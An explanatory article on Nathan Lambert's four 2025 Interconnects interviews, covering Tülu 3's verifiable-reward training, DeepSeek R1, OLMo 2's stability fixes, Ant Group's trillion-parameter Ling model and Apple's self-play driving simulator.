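# Interconnects Interviews in 2025: reasoning models, reinforcement learning and open models after DeepSeek

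## The interview series, its host and its four episodes of 2025

Interconnects is a newsletter and podcast about how laboratories train AI models, mainly language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, founded and runs it. It comes out one to three times a week, with essays, reviews of new models and occasional interviews with researchers. Lambert published four interviews in 2025. They mostly cover reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Both subjects came to occupy much of AI research that year.

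In 2025 Lambert led post-training for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Post-training turns a raw language model into a useful one. He describes his indirect route there in *Farewell Ai2*. He came to Berkeley in 2017 for a doctorate on microelectromechanical devices, decided to work on AI, and struggled to get into the field until he finished in 2022. At Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models, he wrote a blog post that went viral about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that had helped make ChatGPT usable. He started at Ai2 in October 2023 and left around the start of June 2026, judging by the news aggregator traeai, which lists the farewell post under 2 June. He is now executive director of Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on the open science of frontier AI.

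Lambert was building the same kind of system as most of his guests. The January guests were his colleagues, and he had worked on their model's post-training. This background helps him ask about technical details, but it does little to ensure that he scrutinises the answers. In a June 2026 episode, he remarked that he doesn't really say he does interviews, because people criticise him for interrupting the guests.

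### The episodes

The series began on 21 December 2023, when Lambert (2023), in *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI*, talked with two researchers about alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. He told them he wanted to bring "more scientific voices into the AI discourse". Later guests included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype. Interview 11, on 5 December 2024, was with the researcher Finbarr Timbers, about a revival of reinforcement learning that was already under way. Interconnects' episode list gives the four that followed in 2025:

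| No. | Date | Guests | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 January | The leads of OLMo 2, Ai2's language model | What they had learned from training it, and what came next | 1 h 13 min |
| 13 | 12 March | Eugene Vinitsky of New York University | Self-play for self-driving cars, and other uses of reinforcement learning | 1 h 9 min |
| 14 | 29 July | Ross Taylor, a former Meta researcher, on his second visit | Chinese open models, scaling up reasoning, useful tools | 1 h 15 min |
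| 15 | 12 November | The Ling team of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company | The company's new series of open models | 1 h 18 min |

The four episodes total just under five hours. In his *2025 Interconnects year in review*, Lambert counted 80 posts: 19 on prominent model releases, 11 roundups of open models, 4 interviews, 6 of his own talks and 40 others, mostly analysis. Interviews were one post in twenty, so the four are not a survey of the year.

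In 2026 Lambert interviewed the American model builder Arcee AI, Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro, Timbers again and JS Denain of the research group Epoch AI. These interviews brought the podcast to episode 19 by September. He and Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect then made it a monthly conversation about new models, and episode 21 came out on 2 December.

### The stages of training

All four conversations assume a certain order of work. A language model assigns probabilities to text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that software first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token from those so far and repeats this to write an answer one token at a time.

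In pretraining, the first and longest stage, engineers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not consistently answer questions. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Mid-training is a much shorter stage at the end of pretraining. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on data selected to prepare it for particular abilities, for instance data rich in mathematics and code.

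Post-training covers everything after that. Some of it is still imitation, with example answers for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This requires a way to recognise a good answer, but nobody has to supply one in advance. Researchers call the model the "policy", meaning the rule that chooses actions, and each token it writes is an action.

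In *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* (2025), Lambert notes that a laboratory makes only a few big pretraining runs a year and must fit its improvements into those, but can improve post-training more or less continuously and at far lower cost. An institute with a modest budget can therefore do competitive work by starting from someone else's base model, as Ai2 did in 2024.

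### Tülu 3 and verifiable rewards

Tülu 3, which Ai2 released on 21 November 2024, is a post-training recipe and the models trained with it. The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published all its data, code and training settings (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*). Over a little more than four months, the team evaluated about 1,000 versions of its models and kept between 100 and 600 graphics processors busy.

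The recipe begins by training the base model to reproduce example answers written by people or by stronger models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team gathered about 939,000 prompts for this step, including real user conversations, mathematics and coding problems, and requests that a model should refuse. Before training, the team removed any overlap it found between its prompts and the test questions.

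For the next stage, preference tuning, the team collected four answers to each prompt from different models, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team labeled the answer with the highest average "chosen" and a random lower-rated answer "rejected". The direct preference optimization (DPO) algorithm then made the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the model's earlier probabilities as the baseline. The smallest Tülu model, with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 271,000 such pairs.

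The last step had no established name, and the team called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program grades the model's answers. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program compares the final number with the stored solution. If they match, the reward is 10; otherwise it is 0. The program does not reward the intermediate steps. The team used 7,473 of these problems, 7,500 harder ones from a collection called MATH, and about 15,000 instructions with a condition that code can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs.

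Reward alone would let the model drift anywhere that pays, so the training maximises the average of

reward − β × KL(current model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had before this step, and β sets the price of moving. When the team lowered β, the model usually drifted further and its average across all tests fell. The team also tried adding the scores of a learned reward model, a second network that predicts which answers a judge would prefer. GSM8K results were better without it.

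For the 8-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues report these scores after each step:

| After | GSM8K | MATH | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 60.6 |
| Preference tuning | 84.3 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 64.7 |
| RLVR | 87.6 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 65.1 |

On these figures RLVR was the least impressive part of the recipe, adding 0.4 points to the average while using the most processor time. The final run used 8 processors for 65 hours, or 520 processor-hours, against 192 for training on the example answers and 80 for preference tuning. At 70 billion parameters it did not improve the GSM8K score, which was already 93.5. The one large gain came in the 405-billion-parameter version that Ai2 released in early 2025, whose MATH score rose from 59.9 to 67.3.

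Lambert and colleagues present RLVR as a simplification of older methods and say that earlier researchers had already rewarded correct answers, though only in mathematics. They made it part of a general recipe and gave it a name that others adopted. In his farewell post, Lambert admits that Ai2 was "too slow to react to reasoning models", although it had been doing similar work.

### DeepSeek R1

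On 20 January 2025, two days before the OLMo 2 interview appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had sold access to its own reasoning model, o1, since the previous autumn without disclosing how it trained the model. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on a par with o1 and published a technical report along with the model.

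The central experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* produced a model called R1-Zero. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to their company's base model, DeepSeek-V3, without any example answers. Simple rules set the reward. On mathematics and coding problems, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes it, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else 0, and the model earned a further reward for keeping its reasoning and answer in the required format. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with others that the model wrote for the same problem.

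Before this training the model solved 15.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition paper for strong American high-school students, in a single attempt. Afterwards it solved 77.9%. Along the way it took to checking its work and changing its approach, which nobody had shown it how to do at this stage. (The base model had of course read a great deal of worked mathematics on the web.)

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore alternated imitation and reinforcement learning:

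1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable worked examples.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the best, mixed in material on other subjects, and fine-tuned on the whole set of about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again on requests of every kind, now with learned preference scores as well as rules.

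According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, DeepSeek left the preference scores, a learned reward, until last because reasoning skills are fragile at the start and the earlier stages had to make them solid first. R1 scored 79.8% on the same mathematics test, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. That is barely above R1-Zero, so the longer pipeline must have mainly improved readability and general usefulness.

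DeepSeek checked answers, as Ai2 had for Tülu 3, but did so as the first stage of training, starting from a much stronger base model and letting the chains of thought grow. Ai2 had used the method last, on models already trained with imitation and preference tuning, and with answers of at most about 2,000 tokens.

DeepSeek released R1's code and parameters under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. It also expressly permitted distillation (training smaller models on R1's outputs) and released six distilled models of its own. R1 was an open-weight model, not "fully open-source" as the announcement called it, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

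### Why these became the subjects of the year

By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model, Elizabeth Gibney reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. American shares had plunged on its release, and part of the shock was its low training cost. DeepSeek put that cost at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, though Lambert had argued in January that such a model costs much more than the computing time of its final run.

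The published recipe mattered more to researchers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Gibney that almost all the year's reinforcement learning on language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". That slightly overstates R1's influence, since Tülu 3 and the Timbers interview both came before it, in late 2024. R1 added a result too large to ignore and a model that outsiders could examine.

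Reinforcement learning would deserve less credit for R1's ability if DeepSeek had trained the model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the base model's web data would include some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that no such copying had occurred. He found other laboratories' replication attempts more convincing, because they suggested that the recipe works well enough without it.

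DeepSeek's success affected open models partly by prompting other companies to imitate it. In November 2025 Lambert wrote that some Chinese laboratories had begun building open models only after that success, and that many Chinese companies had needed just six months to come near the best open ones (quoted in Willison, 2025). He named Ant Group's Ling team among those that might soon be widely known, six days before he published his interview with them. In March 2026 he called 2025 the year when many companies began to take open models seriously as a path to influence, and said R1 had massively accelerated this. Lambert also campaigns for American investment in open models through his ATOM Project, though he concedes that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build them.

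The interest has lasted longer than the open licences. On the *Interconnects* podcast of December 2026, Brand recalled that "everyone switched to open licenses" when R1 came out. Companies are now moving to licences with conditions tied to revenue, he said, and Amazon's new Ergo model has one.

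## Training and releasing an open base model: the Ai2 and Ant Group interviews

Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's base models, but its OLMo (Open Language Model) project trains base models from scratch. These models are fully open, meaning that Ai2 releases the data, code and training records along with the parameters. In January 2025, Lambert interviewed three of the project's leads, Dirk Groeneveld, who ran pretraining, and Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini, who ran the data work. Interconnects warns that the software-generated transcript attributes remarks poorly, so some may be credited to the wrong speaker.

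Groeneveld dated the project to autumn 2022, when he and others proposed to the chip maker AMD that they train Bloom, an existing open model, on another 300 billion tokens. AMD did not answer until after ChatGPT came out, and by then the field had moved on. The researchers decided instead to recreate Meta's first Llama at its smallest size, 7 billion parameters (7B). They had 2 million hours of graphics-processor time (GPU-hours) on a new supercomputer called Lumi. Engineers were still bringing the machine online, so when something went wrong, the team could not tell whether its own code or the hardware was at fault.

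### The 70B run that failed

In early 2024 Ai2 tried a model ten times larger, and the run stalled after about 1.3 trillion tokens.

At each training step, the software measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts a batch of text, and computes a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to lower the loss. The gradient norm is the overall size of that gradient. Groeneveld's team saw sudden spikes, from which the model recovered quickly but which became more and more frequent. The gradient norm also rose slowly, and whenever it reached 0.4, the run failed. The team lowered the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters), enlarged the batches and adjusted other settings. Each time, the run got a little further but still failed when the norm reached 0.4.

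Experimenting at 70B was too expensive, but the 7B model showed both signs too, even though it trained fine. The team could therefore change a setting on the small model, train it for about 12 hours and see whether the numbers had improved.

Groeneveld's team could also compare its model with Amber, a fully open model from the LLM360 project. Amber had neither the spikes nor the slowly rising gradient norm. Because its makers had published their data and settings, the team could test the differences between the two recipes one at a time, or sometimes two, until its own runs were smooth. This is a good argument for full openness, since the team could not have learned from the parameters alone what Amber's makers had done differently.

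Groeneveld said the biggest difference between the first OLMo and OLMo 2 was the initialisation, the random values that parameters have before training. The old scheme gave later layers smaller values. He thought it was "trying to be too clever", but it had looked better in tests of 100 or 200 billion tokens. On a 7B model, the problems appeared only after about 2 trillion tokens.

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, give the details. OLMo 2 draws every parameter from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. To see why this helps, they passed 50 documents through untrained models and computed

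λ = (1 / number of layers) × log(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖)

where ‖v‖ is the size of the signal at the first layer and ‖v′‖ its size at the last. If λ is near 0, the signal neither explodes nor dies away as it crosses the network. The new scheme came closer to 0 at every width they tried, both for the signal going forward and for the gradient coming back.

They also devised a spike score, the percentage of steps at which a value lies at least seven standard deviations from its average over the last 1,000. These are the main changes they tested:

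| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| New initialisation | Spike score of the gradient norm fell from 0.40 to 0.03 |
| Normalising each layer's outputs instead of its inputs, together with QK-norm, which keeps numbers inside the attention mechanism from growing too large | Spike score fell from 0.108 to 0.069 |
| Exempting the token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) from weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero | Spike score fell from 0.16 to 0.092, and the gradient norm grew less |
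| Removing text that repeats a short sequence 32 times or more | Many spikes disappeared, but the gradient norm still crept up |
| Switching to RMSNorm, a standard way of normalising | No difference |

The paper broadly confirms Groeneveld's account, including the importance of the initialisation. The first result comes from a test that the team set up to produce spikes quickly, mainly by shortening the warm-up at the start of training, so it cannot be used to predict how often a full run would spike. Models with the new initialisation also learn slightly more slowly, but the team made up for this with other settings.

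The full OLMo 2 runs are better evidence. The 7B model trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, the 13B on 5.6 trillion and the 32B on 6.6 trillion, all far beyond the point where the 70B run stalled. But the 32B model is less than half the size of the one that failed. In November 2025 Lambert was still describing 70B as something Ai2 had tried that "didn't work out", so it remains unknown whether the fixes would have saved that run.

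### A sum done on air

Lambert also wanted to know how much computing OLMo 2 had taken. Soldaini's first answer was a little over 5 million GPU-hours for the final 7B and 13B runs, and about as much again for experiments. Groeneveld thought this much too high and worked out the 7B run while the others talked:

5 trillion tokens ÷ 7,000 tokens per second per GPU ≈ 714 million seconds ≈ 198,000 GPU-hours

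Soldaini then checked his laptop and found that he had misremembered: the figure was 500,000.

The token counts in the paper support the correction. At Groeneveld's speed, training the 7B model on 4.05 trillion tokens takes about 160,000 GPU hours. A 13B model trains at a little over half that speed, so its 5.6 trillion tokens take roughly 410,000 more. The total of 570,000 GPU hours would cost a bit over $1 million at $2 an hour. The first complete 7B run had taken 35 days, and Groeneveld said the team could now repeat it in three days, mostly because of newer Nvidia processors.

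### Choices the team was weighing

Several listeners had asked about µP (maximal update parametrisation), a way of setting up networks so that the best learning rate for a small model is also the best for a large one, which would save a lot of expensive trial runs. Groeneveld had it working across model sizes, but the best learning rate changed when the team trained for twice or ten times as long, and he suspected a bug. He didn't think µP was critical, because the team could train a few small models and extrapolate, which it had to do for other decisions anyway.

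The OLMo 2 paper suggests that the exact learning rate matters less than one might expect. Walsh and colleagues trained 7B models at four peak rates. The higher rates did better early, but the lower ones overtook them later, in one comparison only well after 200 billion tokens. A short experiment could easily have picked the wrong rate, as with the old initialisation. Once the team had lowered every rate to zero, as it does in mid-training, average test scores were within about two points.

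Lo described a debate the team had often had about data. One side holds that data must be clean enough for stable training, and that beyond that point more diversity is better. The other side thinks it is "domain effects all the way down", so the team should decide what the model should be good at and keep making the data more like that. The choice affects how a laboratory spends its money and organises its people.

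Ai2's mid-training results support the second view, at least on the tests Ai2 was targeting. Mid-training raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 24.1 to 67.5, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a held-out test of broad knowledge, only from 27.4 to 31.0. The mid-training data included GSM8K's own training questions and thousands of synthetic variations on them. This is legitimate and the paper documents it, but much of the gain is therefore specific to one kind of problem.

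Lo also argued that post-training is "elicitation", meaning that it brings out abilities the base model already has. He cited a Google study in which researchers removed a type of data from pretraining and could not recover the lost ability by fine-tuning. Lambert was starting to agree but, leaving aside reasoning models like o1, thought that enough computing in post-training might still add something new. Groeneveld worried that the team was maximising its base models' test scores without knowing whether high scores indicate a good starting point for post-training.

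Openness also has drawbacks. Lo said "Oh, yeah" when asked whether Ai2 would progress faster if it kept its data private, and called the extra work a time sink. People regularly offer to sell the institute data, but they don't agree to let it release what it buys. Groeneveld would have liked to publish the failed runs too, since there is no other collection of them. But somebody would first have to convert the files and document the purpose of each run, and there is always something more urgent. Ai2 had learned that documentation matters when it released a version of OLMo in July 2024 with little of it. Researchers struggled with that version, and the team ended up recommending the April one instead.

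### What Olmo 3 settled

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in late 2025, again with everything used to make it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 7B and 32B models that are still dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. Groeneveld had hoped to undo some of the stability fixes in this version because he suspected that a few were unnecessary and reduced performance somewhat, but the design stayed largely the same. By November, Lambert was reporting that one fix, QK-norm, seemed to hurt performance on long texts, and Ai2 had not finished investigating.

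Acting on Groeneveld's question about starting points, the team began judging candidate mid-training data partly by how well the resulting model responded to post-training, and it included instructions and worked chains of thought in that data. It also added a separate training stage of 50 to 100 billion tokens of long documents, after which the model can handle about 65,000 tokens at a time.

On the harder MATH problems, the 32B base model improved from 31.0 to 43.8 between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The finished models improved from 49.2 to 96.2. The finished models differ much more than the base models do, which suggests that "eliciting" abilities in post-training can involve a great deal of learning. But Olmo 3's base model had already seen chains of thought in mid-training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the ability was there before post-training.

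The first 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, from the start of training to evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, excluding the research that led to the recipe. The team then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1, which it describes as the strongest fully open reasoning model to date.

### Ant Group's trillion-parameter model

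The November interview was with Ant Group, a much richer organisation that owns the payment service Alipay. Its AI laboratory, Inclusion AI, makes the Ling models and their reasoning versions, called Ring. Richard Bian, who leads product and growth, did most of the talking. Two technical colleagues, Chen Liang and Ziqi Liu, joined him.

Bian said the effort began in February 2025, inspired by DeepSeek, which had shown that advanced AI was "probably not an exclusive game" for those with the best hardware and talent. Ant's chief technology officer took direct charge and brought several existing teams together. They released a model with 293 billion parameters in April and Ling 1T, with a trillion, in the autumn. Getting there in eight months was very fast, but Ant already had a research institute and a strong infrastructure team, and Liu had worked there for about eight years.

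Ling 1T is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which means it sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. It uses about 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation per token as a dense model a twentieth of its size.

Like Ai2, Liu's group began with small experiments it could extrapolate from. It found that the best training settings depended mainly on total computation and hardly at all on how the experts were arranged, and that models kept improving as the share of active parameters went down. Interconnects gives no figures for either result.

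Liang worked on training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. His team tried DeepSeek's published method and found it sometimes slower than 16-bit training, because converting numbers back and forth used up the time saved. Merging the conversion with a neighbouring operation recovered some of that time. The 8-bit format also caused rounding errors. To fit a column of numbers into 8 bits, the software divides them all by the largest. If one is huge, the small ones round to zero, and the error grows as the gradient travels back through the layers. Liang's team noticed that the loss did not match that of a 16-bit run, printed out the errors layer by layer, and traced the fault to attention. They fixed it with QK-norm, which Ai2 had adopted for stability and was now having doubts about. Developers who want the savings of 8-bit training may therefore have to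 accept any harm QK-norm does to performance on long texts.

### Dense or mixture of experts

Ai2 knew the advantages of MoE because it had built OLMoE, a small MoE model that beat its own dense models for the amount of computing used. When the team considered a bigger version, it decided that it could do the engineering but that few others could use the result. "Who's going to run that thing later?" Groeneveld asked. He saw OLMo mainly as a model for researchers to train further and modify, which is much easier with a dense model.

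At 16 bits per parameter, Olmo 3's larger model takes up about 64 gigabytes of memory and fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. Ling 1T needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at 8 bits, because all its experts must be available even though each token uses only a few. Using the extra memory is reasonable for a company that serves a model to many customers from its own data centres, because each answer is cheaper to produce. Soldaini said in January that MoE has a clear advantage for anyone who also runs the model as a service. Ant has its own products to supply, and Bian said MoE was one of the few things the field already agreed on. Both choices make sense for the users each developer had in mind, though by November Ai2 was working on MoE again.

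### Why they release their models

Groeneveld hoped many outsiders would improve OLMo. A university group with 200 processors could test an idea on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and Ai2 could then try it at 30 billion. If it still worked, a company like OpenAI might adopt it, which he was happy to allow. Outsiders need the data and code as well as the parameters to do this work. Ettinger and colleagues give a further reason to release the data. When a model improves after reinforcement learning, only someone who can search its earlier training data can rule out that the data contained the test questions.

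Ant's reasons were more strategic. Bian compared AI to a poker game in which the leaders can keep their cards hidden, but a latecomer does better to be open and learn from others. Lambert says more bluntly in his introduction to the interview that Western companies probably won't pay for Chinese AI services, so open models are these laboratories' only way to gain influence in the West. The two explanations are compatible, but under either one Ant could become less open if its position improves. Bian promised only to stay open "for as long as we can". The following February, Ant released new trillion-parameter versions of Ling and Ring, which *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists among the open-weight models of that season.

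Most developers have taken Ant's approach to openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names only a few groups that meet the fuller standard, among them Ai2, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

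Lambert asked Bian why China had about twice as many serious open laboratories as the United States. Speaking for himself, not Ant, Bian again cited DeepSeek's example and said that sharing makes sense when everyone is still exploring. Lambert added that American companies act as though a transformative discovery is a year or two away, partly to raise money, and a company that believes this has little reason to share. These are the impressions of two well-placed people, and they are more about why Chinese laboratories publish their models than about why the models are good.

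### How far behind open models are

Many people suspect that open models, many of them Chinese, look better than they are because their developers train them towards well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, offers some indirect evidence. It used 17 benchmarks to estimate how long open models took to match the best closed ones. The delay was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Tuning to public tests would produce this difference, but the private tests may instead measure abilities in which open models are weaker. The comparison covers open models in general, so it can't show that Chinese laboratories tune to tests more than others do. Ai2's public mid-training data shows that a fully open developer also trains towards well-known tests.

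The gap had been smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1. Epoch AI estimates that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert argued that the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on ability. He expected open models to win a growing share of repetitive, automated work, and closed laboratories to pull ahead where they can train directly on feedback from their users.

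*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the lag, counting the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, from the United States, was 177 days behind.

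## Scaling reinforcement learning in simulation: the Eugene Vinitsky interview

In March 2025, Eugene Vinitsky described to Lambert a system that learned to drive without human examples, unlike base models such as OLMo, which learn from text that people have written. Vinitsky is a professor of transportation engineering at New York University, and he and Lambert were doctoral students together at Berkeley. He worked on the system at Apple, where about eight researchers and engineers spent a year and a half on it.

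### Good play in Go and on the road

In Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, Vinitsky defines self-play as anything in which an agent plays a copy of itself, though he says experts disagree about the boundaries. Self-play is appealing because the other players improve along with the agent, so the task keeps getting harder without anyone designing harder tasks. He calls it perhaps the only known way to build superhuman agents, and gives Go as an example.

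In Go, one player's win is the other's loss. A game like this has a best way to play, a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This gives self-play a definite target, though Go is too big for anyone to have found the equilibrium.

Driving has no such target. It is a general-sum game, in which everyone can do well or badly together, and many conventions work as long as all the drivers share them. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), from Vinitsky's group, notes that most successes of self-play had come in zero-sum games. Vinitsky told Lambert that cars that only meet copies of themselves might learn to flash their blinkers left, left, right, right, left, left to mean "I'm turning left at 25 miles per hour". They would coordinate perfectly with each other but be dangerous to anyone else.

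One remedy would be to fill the simulator with realistic human drivers. Vinitsky thought a car could learn very quickly in such traffic, but nobody has a good enough model of human driving. He pointed out that anyone who had one would have little need for reinforcement learning, because the model could drive the car. The Apple team instead made the other cars so varied and unpredictable that a private code would be of little use.

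### How the Apple experiment worked

A self-driving car usually has four layers of software. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar into a list of objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control works the steering and pedals. The Apple network replaces prediction, planning and some of control. The simulator supplies the positions and speeds of nearby objects, so the network does no perception.

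*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, Gigaflow. It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The team took eight town maps with 136 km of road from CARLA, an open driving simulator, and stretched, skewed and mirrored them into 128 variants. Gigaflow places road users at random and gives them destinations. Every 0.3 simulated seconds, each road user chooses one of 12 combinations of changes to its forward and sideways acceleration. It can see the nearby road and the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations.

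A single network of about 3 million parameters controls every agent in Gigaflow. It receives each agent's size, responsiveness to the controls and reward weights, so the same network can act as a lorry, a cyclist or a pedestrian. However, as *SHRED* (2026) points out, all agents, including pedestrians, move according to the same vehicle dynamics.

The reward has nine terms. Agents earn points for reaching waypoints and lose them for leaving the road, braking harshly, reversing or running red lights, among other things. The collision term is

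−(α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second)

where Gigaflow draws α at random between 0 and 3 for each agent. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most reckless driver 1 point and the most careful one 4. Because Gigaflow randomises most of the other weights too, some agents will drive the wrong way down a road. The team also made up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% brake for no reason.

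For training, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. A second network of the same size estimates how much reward lies ahead. From its estimates, PPO computes each action's advantage A, which is roughly how much better things went than expected. It then maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. Good actions become more likely, but PPO has nothing to gain from raising a probability by more than 20% on one batch of experience. Most driving is uneventful and has an advantage near zero. The team discarded about 80% of the samples for this reason, which made training 2.3 times faster.

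For roughly the first ten hours, the cars mostly crash into each other. Crashed cars stop where they are, which Vinitsky found useful because the others then learn to drive around obstacles. In one test, cars in several lanes had to merge into one. After 10 billion samples, the cars sometimes managed this from the far lane, and after 100 billion they all did so reliably.

### His figures and the paper's

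| | Vinitsky in the interview | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven in training | 1.6 billion km | 1.6 billion km |
| Driving time | About 10,000 years | 9,500 years |
| Samples | A trillion | Over a trillion |
| Road users at any moment | About a million | Up to 5.76 million |
| Length of training | Two or three days | Just under 10 days on eight processors |
| Distance between crashes | 1 million miles | Over 3 million km (1.9 million miles) |
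| The same for human drivers | 20,000 to 100,000 miles | 15,000 to 515,000 miles |

The large numbers are consistent with each other. A trillion steps of 0.3 seconds is about 9,500 years. Driving 1.6 billion km in 10,000 years means an average speed of about 18 km/h for each car, which is slow but reasonable for city streets full of junctions, traffic jams and wrecks. Vinitsky's training time would be right only for a machine with about four times as many processors. At the paper's price of under $5 per million km, the whole run cost less than $8,000.

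The comparison with human drivers is much weaker. To measure the crash rate, the team filled each simulated world with 50 copies of the policy and no other road users, set them all to drive conservatively, and removed the random disturbances to their movement. The human figures come from real traffic and vary greatly with what is counted. The longer distance is for crashes reported to the police across the United States, and the shorter one is for San Francisco. Gigaflow's cars went 4 to 120 times as far between crashes, depending on which human figure is used.

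The benchmarks are better evidence, because there the policy met drivers it had never trained with. The team ran one policy on all three, without further training, against systems built for each:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier score | Who drives the other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 | Hand-written rules |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 | A car-following formula |
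| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 | A car-following formula, along paths that humans drove |

Waymax has no overall score, so the team devised one from progress, collisions and departures from the road. The team's policy was in 187 collisions across 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team reviewed each collision and judged that in five of them the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash.

These results make it unlikely that the cars had come to rely on a private code. But the tests involve less human driving than Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest when they describe the policy as driving "amidst recorded human drivers". The scenes start from recorded human traffic, but a formula then sets the other cars' speeds to keep a safe gap to the car in front, so no human reacts to anything the policy does.

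### From simulation to the road

Vinitsky told Lambert that the "extreme version" of the claim was human-level driving without human data. He immediately added that this was all in simulation, where the ability to measure human-level driving is limited. He still thought a carmaker with good perception software could put the policy on a road with a safety driver and things would be "pretty okay". The paper is more cautious, stating that nobody can make claims about the physical world until someone has transferred such a policy to it.

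Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with far less computing power, using one processor for 8 to 10 days per model. On the standard CARLA routes their two models scored 30 and 29, against Gigaflow's 93. The second, a transformer, hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it often broke the rules at red lights and stop signs. Most of its red-light offences arose because the two simulators define them differently. In about 16% of the cases they reviewed, though, the car avoided the simulated stop line, which covers only the lane entering the junction, by driving through the oncoming lane.

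Another of their tests is similar to the blinker example. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that should give way. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the road markings from the cars changed the outcome only once. The cars had learned to avoid each other without relying on traffic law. The team had not rewarded them for obeying these markings, so the result fits Vinitsky's remark that stop signs are a human concept that designers have to encode.

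His group has since gone back to using human data, in very small amounts. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), with Vinitsky as last author, warn that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow used nine hand-tuned reward terms to avoid this, which they consider a drawback. Their reward is just +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They add a penalty for deviating from a small network that imitates human drivers, much as Tülu 3's training penalized the model for deviating from its starting point.

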